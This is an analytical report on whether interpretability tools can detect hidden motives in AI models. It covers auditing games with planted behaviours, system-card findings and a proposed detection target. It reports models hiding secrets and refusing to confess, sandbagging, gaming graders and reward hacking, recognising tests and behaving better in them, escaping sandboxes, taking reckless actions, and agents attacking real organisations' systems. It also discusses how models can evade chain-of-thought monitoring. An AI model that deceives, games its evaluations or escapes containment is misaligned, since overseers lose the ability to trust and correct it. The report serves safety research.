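- Other models received an extra instruction in code and obeyed it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52%.
- A third group had learned to assume that the user was a man or a woman, and to deny knowing which. The oracle again did better than the earlier interpretability methods.

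On two of the three tasks, the oracle matched or beat the best black-box method, meaning one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. That method simply had the model continue the user's side of the conversation from an opening such as "The secret is...".

An oracle can also seem to uncover what a model is thinking when it is only using the model's prompt, because internal activity contains much of the surrounding text and the oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Reconstructed text can't explain the results above, because the secrets weren't in the text the target models were processing when the researchers recorded their activity.

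Karvonen and colleagues ran a stricter test in which they trained models on facts about 100 fictional characters. They recorded each model's activations as it read only a character's name, then asked the oracle for details such as the character's favourite food. Oracles for three open-weights models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained versions, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles extracted some real information, but much less than the models had learned. The oracles also gave answers when they had little basis for them, because nobody had trained them to express doubt.

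### AuditBench

A test of one hidden motive in one model can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, AuditBench, by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weights model. The behaviours include flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests, inventing citations about AI safety and praising only researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models.

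Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods. In the milder one, they showed the model answers that gave nothing away. In the stricter one, they also marked confessions as bad answers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models taught from documents confessed in about 51% of tests and models taught from conversations in about 9%. After the stricter method, the rates were about 2% for models taught from documents and 1% for those taught from conversations.

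The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses, winning if any of them was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it won 35.5% of the time.

The most successful tools were black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's responses. The agent won 58.0% of the time with the best of them, which had the target continue raw text without chat formatting. It won 53.2% of the time when the target wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% when the start of the target's answers was written for it. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than conversation.

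Tools that read or altered internal activity did worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of target, as did the logit lens, an older technique that translates a middle layer's activity into likely next words. Activation oracles were among the better internal tools. Steering the target towards honesty, by adding a direction to its internal activity, cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

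Some individual cases look better for interpretability. For one of the models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by showing features for AI governance and regulation, and an activation oracle raised it to 14, but two black-box tools reached 15. No internal tool helped with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. A black-box tool exposed it easily by having the model write the user's messages, in which it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

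A tool can also produce the right clue without the auditor understanding it. In models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve. If so, detection rates with the same tools could rise in a year or two without any progress in interpretability.

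### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic returned to its original game with a new method, the natural language autoencoder, which combines an autoencoder's training with an oracle's plain-English output. It uses two models. The first turns a recording of internal activity into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the recording from that text alone. Training minimises the reconstruction error, as it does for a sparse autoencoder. Leaving something important out of the text should make the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the first model to include it. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

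This training goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers began by training the first model on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of what a model might be attending to in a passage. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text that still allowed better and better reconstructions. Because of the summaries, the explanations may have inherited some of Claude's assumptions about how models think.

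The explanations do have some connection to what the model computes. When asked to complete a couplet, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to plan to end it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the intervention worked only about half the time.

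Individual statements are much less reliable. The explanations make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. For example, one explanation of a passage on Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur at several points in the text are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

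For the new round of the hidden-objective game, the researchers trained the autoencoder on general text without the invented documents, and some agents had no access to the target's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these agents still won 12–15% of the time. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the explanations of the target's activity mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same text showed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them.

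The researchers read the activity just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Natural language autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train autoencoders on several.

That would take a lot of computation. Training on one layer of a model with 27 billion parameters took 16 chips a day and a half, or 576 chip-hours, while Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model in about 90 chip-hours. Each recording produces around 500 tokens of explanation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would generate 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

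### How much internal access adds

The value of an interpretability tool in these games is the detection rate with it minus the rate without it. In the 2026 game, agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time and agents without one won less than 3% of the time, so the tool added 9 to 15 percentage points. The agents without it had other interpretability tools, so this difference measures what the autoencoder added beyond those tools. Access to the model's internals as a whole could have added slightly more.

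AuditBench allows the same subtraction for four kinds of target. The table gives the average for the five internal tools, compared with conversation alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

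Each row covers 14 models, so the rows count equally in the overall average, which is roughly zero. Honesty steering is much of the reason the average is so low. The other four tools added about three points on average, and the best black-box tool added 22.5.

The last row is the most relevant to a model that hides its aims well. Nine of the twelve tools made the agent worse on those targets, and no tool, internal or black-box, raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 attempts per tool, a gain of that size is about five extra successes, which could easily be chance.

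How useful interpretability looks depends on what it is compared with. On the easiest targets in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, internal tools modestly raised the success rate, from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9%, but the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. The 9 to 15 point gain Anthropic reported might also shrink if its agents had AuditBench's best black-box tools as well. However, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming in a game Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025.

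### Useful tools and full understanding

Disappointing results for sparse autoencoders have also changed some researchers' goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for them in March 2025 and later turned to what it calls "pragmatic" interpretability, which judges methods by whether they help with concrete tasks. Activation oracles fit this approach well, since they answer an auditor's question without showing how the model or the oracle arrived at the answer.

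Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle's answer has no parts to examine, whereas researchers can test a traced circuit and build on the result. An oracle may also add its own inferences, which is less of a risk with a probe or sparse autoencoder because the operation it performs on the activity is so simple. Natural language autoencoders share this weakness, and they may miss whatever a model can't put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model might be unable to describe a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even though mechanistic methods could detect it.

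The case for the pragmatic approach is that the older tools, though transparent, have rarely helped auditors win. A tool that nobody fully understands could also meet Anthropic's 2027 target for detection, though Amodei's broader "MRI" would be harder to achieve by asking one question at a time. But even for detection, auditors need a way to check an oracle's answers. Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to suggest explanations, then tries to corroborate them by other means.

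### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws are probably easier to find, in one respect, than flaws that develop gradually over the whole of training, which might be more diffuse. Training a model on a single narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal activity, and Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that simple tools can often reveal what the training was about. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training of some of their secret-keeping models to make the models harder to read, but they still describe their tests as simplified and narrow.

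In another respect, planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained specifically not to confess their flaws, while a real model with a bad habit might not hide it. Flattery, for instance, shows up in ordinary answers, and the agent found it reliably through conversation. Nobody knows which kind of planted flaw most resembles the flaws of future models, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds.

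The auditors in these games also know there is something to find. AuditBench allows ten guesses and doesn't report how often auditors raise false alarms on models without a planted flaw, which a developer would need to know. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a serious hidden flaw, and a tool flags half of the flawed models and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 5 with the flaw and about 50 without it, so only about 1 alarm in 11 would be correct.

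In January 2026, Anthropic ran a blind auditing game with two sound models and three versions of an internal model that it had trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the sound ones. The result is encouraging, but the sample was very small, and the sabotaging models were easy to catch because nobody had trained them to make their sabotage hard to detect.

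Most of the other test models were well behind the frontier. The secret-keeping models had 9 billion or 70 billion parameters, AuditBench's main results come from a single 70-billion-parameter model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was about a year and a half old when the natural language autoencoders were tested on it. A more capable model might conceal a flaw better. It might also explain its own activity better, as an oracle or as part of a natural language autoencoder, but none of these tests varied only the size of the model.

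### Whether scores have risen

The hidden-objective game has the longest record, but its scores can't be read as a trend. Three of four human teams won in March 2025, single agents won 13% of the time in July 2025, and agents with natural language autoencoders won 12–15% of the time in May 2026. The last group worked without the training data that earlier successes had depended on, so a similar score is a real advance. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran these agents on a different model with different software, and adjusted the grading to give more credit for evidence from a model's internal activity. They say their results are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

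The secret-keeping tasks allow a fairer comparison, because Karvonen and colleagues used the same models and prompts as the study that supplied their baselines, which was also from 2025. The best interpretability score rose from 4% to 21% on the secret word and from 52% to 59% on the coded instruction. Two results per task are too few to estimate a rate of progress, and scores improved far more on one task than on the other. AuditBench is better suited to measuring a trend because its models, agent and scoring are public. Researchers could rerun it every year with the latest tools, but they would also need to rerun the old tools with the latest agent to avoid mistaking a better agent for better interpretability.

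## Interpretability in safety checks of released models

Since September 2025, Anthropic has used interpretability on its new commercial models before releasing them. It publishes the results in system cards, the technical reports that describe how a developer built and tested a model. Nobody planted a flaw in these models for auditors to find, so the auditors can't be scored. Readers can still look for whether interpretability found anything that other tests missed, and whether the company then acted differently.

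### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic has mainly used interpretability in these checks to find out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. An early example was the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment, in which the altered model behaved worse. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes the procedure as Anthropic had developed it by April 2026. Researchers look for internal signs that the model has recognised a test, even when it hasn't written that it has, then suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes.

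In the simplest version, researchers find a direction **v** that is active when a model treats a situation as a test, and replace the model's activity **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − *a***v**,

where *a* sets the strength of the change. If the model misbehaves in a share *p* of scenarios normally and a share *p*′ with the direction suppressed, then *p*′ − *p* is a rough estimate of how much the test flatters it. Any disturbance can make a network behave worse, so researchers also need a control, such as suppressing an unrelated direction equally hard. The estimate also misses any awareness that the model represents in some other way.

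Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April as a striking leap over its previous best model. *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, a blog post by the software company remio, reports that the model showed internal signs of recognising a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Some of those transcripts contained no written hint of suspicion, so a person reading only the model's words would have missed the signs.

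Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Fewer than 1% of transcripts in its basic behavioural audit mentioned evaluation, according to the technology site allthings.how. Yet when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic considered this moderately concerning and wrote that it needed further work, but released the model without fully resolving it. Anthropic had also asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the card's alignment section, which covers whether the model aims and behaves as its developers intended. Mythos Preview noted that Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure and that questions about test awareness remained open.

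This is the clearest case of interpretability adding something to a release check, because a model's answers alone can't show how it would have answered if it hadn't recognised the test. The finding shows that the behavioural scores are somewhat too good, but not what the model would do in any particular real situation.

The difficulty has grown since. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

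Test recognition also makes an otherwise impressive result harder to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newest model may be more restrained, or it may be better at recognizing tests. Rerunning the scenarios with its internal signs of test recognition suppressed would help distinguish between these explanations.

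### Watching a model during training

Anthropic also applied interpretability to Mythos Preview during training. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. The pipeline flagged transcripts in which sparse autoencoder features were active for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended).

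This makes interpretability useful earlier, when developers can still change the model, but it is in tension with Amodei's advice to keep interpretability separate from training. Sampling only a small share of transcripts reduces the risk that the model learns to evade the tools, but doesn't remove it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In behavioural tests, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic wrote in the system card that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware the actions were transgressive as it took them. Interpretability thus helped to explain the problem, which matters for the remedy, because teaching a model which actions are off limits will do little good if it already represents them as off limits and takes them anyway.

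The other finding concerned coding exercises that gave the model strong opportunities to game the program marking its work. In about 24% of these training episodes, the model had a hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% it exploited this, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's summary of the card. The model almost never put this awareness into words. The awareness changed how the model presented its work, for example by leading it to hedge or advertise its own transparency, but did not affect the code. This makes the finding less alarming than the 24% figure alone would be, though a model's honesty is harder to judge when it adjusts its presentation for a grader.

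### Whether a finding changed a release

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 despite these findings. It held Mythos Preview back from general release, but because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities rather than findings like these. Interpretability may have led to changes during training that never appeared in a system card. On the public record, interpretability has informed Anthropic's judgement of its models but has not stopped a launch.

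Real incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The company had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The break-ins began in April, before Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, also rated the risk "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company had by then added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment testing, all of which test behaviour.

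The structure of Anthropic's safety case suggests why interpretability rarely decides anything. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company calls it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It gives four grounds:

- experience with its earlier models
- experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour
- the particular training these models received
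- the alignment assessment, to which interpretability contributes.

Anthropic says one limitation of the whole argument is that it may have underestimated the model's awareness of being tested. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that when Anthropic updated the case for Mythos 5.2, it accepted that the model's greater abilities had weakened the claim based on the alignment assessment. It kept its conclusion because it considered the other grounds sufficient. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, but worried that a case built from small updates to earlier cases could stay in use after it stopped being credible. If the conclusion still holds after the only ground that includes interpretability was weakened, then better or worse interpretability would not have changed the decision.

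Outside checks don't fill the gap. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Opus 5.5's capabilities before release. It looked at whether the model would speed up AI research but did not try to assess the model's alignment.

Most of the detailed evidence about interpretability in release checks concerns Anthropic, and other developers may not do the same. Google published a model card and a safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, as Mowshowitz noted in October, and OpenAI has published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. The three companies have no interpretability test in common, so readers can't compare detection rates across their reports. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula in Norway, compares Anthropic's card with OpenAI's and Google's, but it assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are and does not evaluate the models.

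### The Roadmap goal and its retirement

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap of February 2026, a public list of dated safety goals, included interpretability in a broader goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The constitution is the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The interpretability part and the tests of it were both due by 1 October 2026. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October.

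| Part of the goal | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use interpretability to get a meaningful signal that behavioural methods miss | In regular use; Anthropic gave no measure of the added signal |
| Test the assessment on deliberately misaligned models | Done, but less extensively than Anthropic had intended |

Anthropic wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and featured in all recent system cards. That shows routine use, but the company had set itself a higher standard. The Opus 4.7 result arguably meets that standard, since no behavioural method would have produced it. But Anthropic did not claim to have met it, and without a measure agreed beforehand, there is no way to judge whether a close result succeeded.

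Another goal on the same Roadmap shows how a measurable target can work. Anthropic wanted an automated system that could attack its safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounty programme. It compared the two on 24 combinations of question and safeguard. The automated system won 23 and at least matched the best human in the other, so Anthropic marked the goal completed. A similar goal for interpretability might set a number of planted flaws that auditors must find with the tools but miss without them.

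By late November, Anthropic had not set a new alignment goal to replace the old one. It says it is considering which goals would be most effective and will publish more later. The same Roadmap still lists consistent, systematic alignment audits among the things the company expects to have in place by the time its AI could automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. The closest current goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. That would be useful, but it would monitor what models do rather than how they work.

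Release schedules are part of the problem, as Anthropic had warned. It released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in between, so the launches were 38 days apart on average. The retired goal even allowed Anthropic to start using a model internally before completing the audit, as long as it finished the audit within a reasonable time.

### Counting towards the 2027 target

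Anthropic's aim for 2027 is that interpretability can reliably detect most model problems. One way to make this countable is to divide the problems that interpretability flagged by all the problems later known:

*R* = *F* / *K*.

"Most" would then mean *R* is above one half. If it is unclear how people noticed *u* of the problems, the true value of *R* lies between *F*/*K* and (*F* + *u*)/*K*. The stricter version used here counts a problem towards *F* only if interpretability revealed it first.

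The most consequential cases are the unauthorised actions by AI agents in mid-2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

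Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. Amodei mentions similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic but doesn't explain how anyone noticed them. Months passed between the first break-in and the disclosure, possibly because detection, investigation or both were slow.

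| Problem | Where it occurred | How people first noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken test recognition in Mythos Preview | Tests | Interpretability |
| More deception from Opus 4.7 when test recognition is suppressed | Tests | Interpretability |
| Hidden awareness of grading in Fable 5 | Training | Interpretability |
| Reckless actions by Mythos 5 | Tests | Behaviour |
| Leaving the sandbox, in Mythos 5 and later models | Tests | Behaviour |
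| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Real systems | The victim |
| Claude models' break-ins at three organisations | Real systems | Unclear |

If each row counts once, *R* is between 3/7 and 4/7, or 43% to 57%, which would put the target within reach. But the first three rows all describe one problem, a model's hidden awareness that someone is testing or grading it. If those rows count as one, *R* falls to between 20% and 40%. In the two cases of harm to real systems, interpretability revealed the problem first at most once.

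These figures don't estimate how good interpretability is, because the list is short, comes mostly from one company's reports, and depends on what counts as a separate problem. People can also disagree about whether something is a problem at all. In October Mowshowitz passed on a user's report that Opus 5.5 had started pretending it couldn't identify the author of a text, although users could still get it to identify them. He called this sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but someone worried about anonymous writers' privacy might call it good behaviour.

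The larger obstacle is that *K* leaves out problems nobody has found. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their solution is to catch fish twice and see how many turn up both times. Developers could do this with two teams, one using interpretability and the other using behavioural tests, that don't share results. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ problems and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

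*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose interpretability finds 6 problems, behavioural tests find 10, and 3 are on both lists, so the teams have found 13 in all. Interpretability found 3 of the 10 problems that behavioural tests found, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all problems, the estimated total is 20. This estimate assumes that problems missed by one method are no harder than others for the second method to find. A model that hides its aims well could make the same problems hard to find with both methods, and the true total would then be higher. The system cards don't give the overlap needed for this calculation, because Anthropic's researchers combine the methods in one assessment.

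### Chain of thought as a second window

Developers can also look for hidden motives by reading a model's chain of thought. When a model works through a hard problem in words, those words are part of the process that produces the answer, so they can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. Reading them requires no dictionary, probe or access to internal activity, and a second AI model can do it.

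Monitoring the chain of thought also takes far less compute than using a natural language autoencoder. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript with an autoencoder would generate millions of tokens, while a chain-of-thought monitor has to read only the original 10,000. A company whose agents produce enormous amounts of text every day may therefore be able to monitor the chain of thought in all of it but have to save the autoencoder for suspicious cases.

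Investigators relied on this kind of evidence after the attack on Hugging Face. METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Partly from these records, METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation scored them. The evidence was in plain language, but nobody acted on it in time to stop the attack. Mowshowitz noted in October that METR had since red-teamed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and that more work remained.

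Reading a model's chain of thought can miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Researchers looked inside the models and found unwritten test recognition in Mythos Preview and unwritten awareness of grading in Fable 5. Training can make this worse, because if developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down. OpenAI found chain of thought less dependable as evidence in its 2026 models.

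Reading a model's chain of thought and using interpretability therefore work best together. Chain of thought can cover a large volume of ordinary use, and interpretability can check samples of that use for motives the model left out of its written reasoning. If a model stopped reasoning in readable words, the easier method would be lost and interpretability would have to cover much more.

### Whether the target is achievable, or worth pursuing

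Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, doubts that the field will become reliable enough to rule out deception. He argued in a May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that today's methods make errors, that researchers struggle to measure those errors, and that failing to find deception is very different from showing that there is none. If a sparse autoencoder lacks a feature for some kind of deceit, its output doesn't show that the feature is missing. Nanda's argument is a strong objection to Amodei's "MRI" but a weaker one to the 2027 target, which allows interpretability to miss some problems.

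Nanda counters his own argument by noting that no other method looks likely to reach that standard either. Behavioural tests fail when a model recognises them, so he recommends several imperfect layers of defence, including interpretability. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of serious problems and interpretability misses 60%. If their misses are unrelated, the two together miss only 12%. But if the problems that escape behavioural tests are well concealed and interpretability misses 90% of them, adding it only reduces the share missed from 20% to 18%. Results with planted flaws point towards the worse case, since no tool helped much on the models trained most strictly not to confess. The findings on test recognition point the other way, because interpretability revealed what the models' behaviour concealed.

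Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott raised a more basic objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They argued that researchers are trying to explain an enormous network briefly enough for a person to grasp, and that no such explanation may exist. People don't understand weather or the brain by tracing each small part, and a model may be complex in the same way. They preferred to work from the top down, studying large-scale patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

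The difficulties with circuit tracing partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott, because a person may need hours to understand one short answer. But they object to explaining models from their smallest parts, which a release check doesn't require. When Anthropic's researchers suppress a model's recognition of tests, they change one broad pattern and measure the effect on behaviour, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Even if they are right that a full explanation is impossible, the 2027 target could still be met, just as a doctor can detect a fever without a theory of the whole body. Their argument casts more doubt on the hope of predicting failures from a model's mechanism.

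Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), would instead put the effort into controlling AI systems through audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs. These methods check or restrict what a system does, and people already use them with other complex systems they don't fully understand. The July attack fits this view rather well, because better isolating OpenAI's agents from the outside world could have prevented it regardless of the agents' goals.

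Behaviour is good evidence only if it stays the same when the stakes change. Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its recognition of a test, and Mythos 5.2 suspects tests more often than its predecessors did. Monitoring models in real use avoids this problem because the situation is real, but it may catch a dangerous action only after the model has begun it. That was tolerable in the Hugging Face attack, which did little economic damage. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, and a warning from the victim would then come too late.

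## Methods for comparing the two rates of progress

Capability and interpretability are not measured in a common unit. METR measures capability in hours of human work, while interpretability researchers count features, calculate reconstruction errors or record how often auditors find a planted flaw. Amodei calls the situation "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", and comparing the speeds of the two requires tying both to the same outcome, such as a date or the chance of catching a dangerous model.

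Many of the scores also rank models or methods without measuring how much better one is than another. A tool that finds 40% of planted flaws is probably better than one that finds 20%, but it may still miss the flaws that matter, which would make it hardly better.

### Threshold dates

One way round the problem is to compare dates. A forecaster needs one probability distribution for when powerful AI will arrive and another for when interpretability will mature. If the two are independent, the chance that interpretability comes first is

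*P* = ∫ *f*(*t*) [1 − *G*(*t*)] d*t*,

where *f*(*t*) is the probability density for interpretability maturing at time *t*, and *G*(*t*) is the chance that powerful AI has arrived by then. In words, take each possible date for interpretability, work out the chance that powerful AI is still to come, and average the results.

Amodei doesn't specify how likely each year is within his "5 to 10 years". As an illustration, suppose interpretability is equally likely to mature at any time from April 2030 to April 2035, which makes the average date October 2032. If powerful AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2037, then on average about four and a quarter of those ten years remain when interpretability matures, so the chance that interpretability comes first is a little over 42%.

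| When powerful AI arrives | Chance that interpretability is first |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0% |
| Evenly spread over 2027 to 2037 | About 42% |
| Evenly spread over 2027 to 2073 (median 2050) | About 87% |

The last row uses the surveyed experts' median of 2050, but the even spread around it is invented. A weaker conclusion holds without that spread. If at least half the probability lies after 2050 and interpretability matures by 2035, interpretability has at least an even chance of being first. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so on Amodei's dates interpretability has at most a 35–65% chance of maturing first.

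The result also depends on the interpretability date. In the middle row, fixing that date at April 2030 raises the chance to about 67%, and fixing it at April 2035 lowers it to about 17%. A one-year shift in either forecast changes the chance by ten percentage points. The capability forecast has a larger effect only because people disagree about it by decades, whereas Amodei's window for interpretability is five years wide.

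The narrow window for interpretability comes from one sentence by one executive, Amodei, while about 1,900 people have forecast the first general AI system on Metaculus, so the narrowness is not a sign of better knowledge. Amodei said only that he would "bet strongly" on it. If that means 80%, and interpretability otherwise arrives after 2037 or never, the 42% falls to 34%.

The probability also does not measure how much being late would matter. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, the probability is 0% whether interpretability is two years late or seven. The calculation treats the two dates as independent, although a deliberate delay or AI systems that do interpretability research could move both.

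### The lag on a fixed task

Researchers can avoid forecasting by asking how old the newest model is on which a particular analysis works:

lag = date of the analysis − release date of the model.

If the lag shrinks from year to year, interpretability is catching up on that task. In the studies described earlier, the lag for commercial models ranged from 11 weeks to 15 months, but each study used a different analysis.

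A lag in months corresponds to a difference in capability. If time horizons double every *d* months, the newest models have horizons 2^(lag/*d*) times as long as the model under study. With a doubling time of four months, a nine-month lag means that the newest models can handle tasks nearly five times as long. If the doubling time fell to 64 days, as it might if Anthropic's recent acceleration applied to time horizons, the same lag would mean tasks about 19 times as long. Interpretability could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the capability gap between the models it has examined and the newest ones grows.

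In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring the lag directly. They took 184 interpretability papers from an existing survey and looked up the MMLU score of the largest open-weights model in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, on which guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available by then. A small group of papers studied models that scored 70% or more.

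Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the lag is partly due to engineering. A well-equipped laboratory can study a model with 70 billion parameters, but one with 530 billion needs about a terabyte of GPU memory just to load. Their explanation is plausible, but they had an interest in it because they were presenting a shared service that runs other researchers' experiments on large models. If they are right, the lag reflects who can afford the hardware as much as what the methods can do. Their data also end in 2024.

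Old models are common in linguistics as well. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on what language models know about syntax, found that 58% of the results came from BERT (a 2018 Google model) and its variants. That share exaggerates the present lag, because the review pools papers from many years and interest in the topic peaked in 2022. More recent work mostly uses models that generate text, as today's chatbots do.

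The method's main flaw is that "works" is too loosely defined. A sparse autoencoder will produce features for almost any model, even if they are useless to an auditor, so a short lag can mean only that the software ran. A useful version of the method would specify the analysis and a pass mark in advance, for example by requiring auditors to find half of a standard set of planted flaws. Researchers would also have to try the analysis on the newest models and report failures. At present, a paper might use an old model because the analysis fails on newer ones, or just because the old one was cheaper.

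### Growth rates

A doubling time for interpretability can't be meaningfully compared with METR's. Anthropic's feature count, for example, doubled five times within one study of one model only because the researchers chose bigger dictionaries.

Better data wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because a doubling time depends on the scale of measurement. If a quantity *x* doubles every *d* months, then *x*ᵏ doubles every *d*/*k* months. The area of a growing square doubles twice as often as the length of its side, though both describe the same growth. Similarly, if understanding grows as the square root of the number of features, it doubles half as often as that number does. Nobody knows whether the right power is a half, one or something else, or whether the relationship is a power at all.

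Capability measures have the same ambiguity. By the rule of thumb that Naam cites, exponential growth in the time horizon, doubling every 130 days, describes the same progress as a linear rise of 14 points a year in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fithian also found that a doubling of the time horizon isn't the same size of step at every point on the scale.

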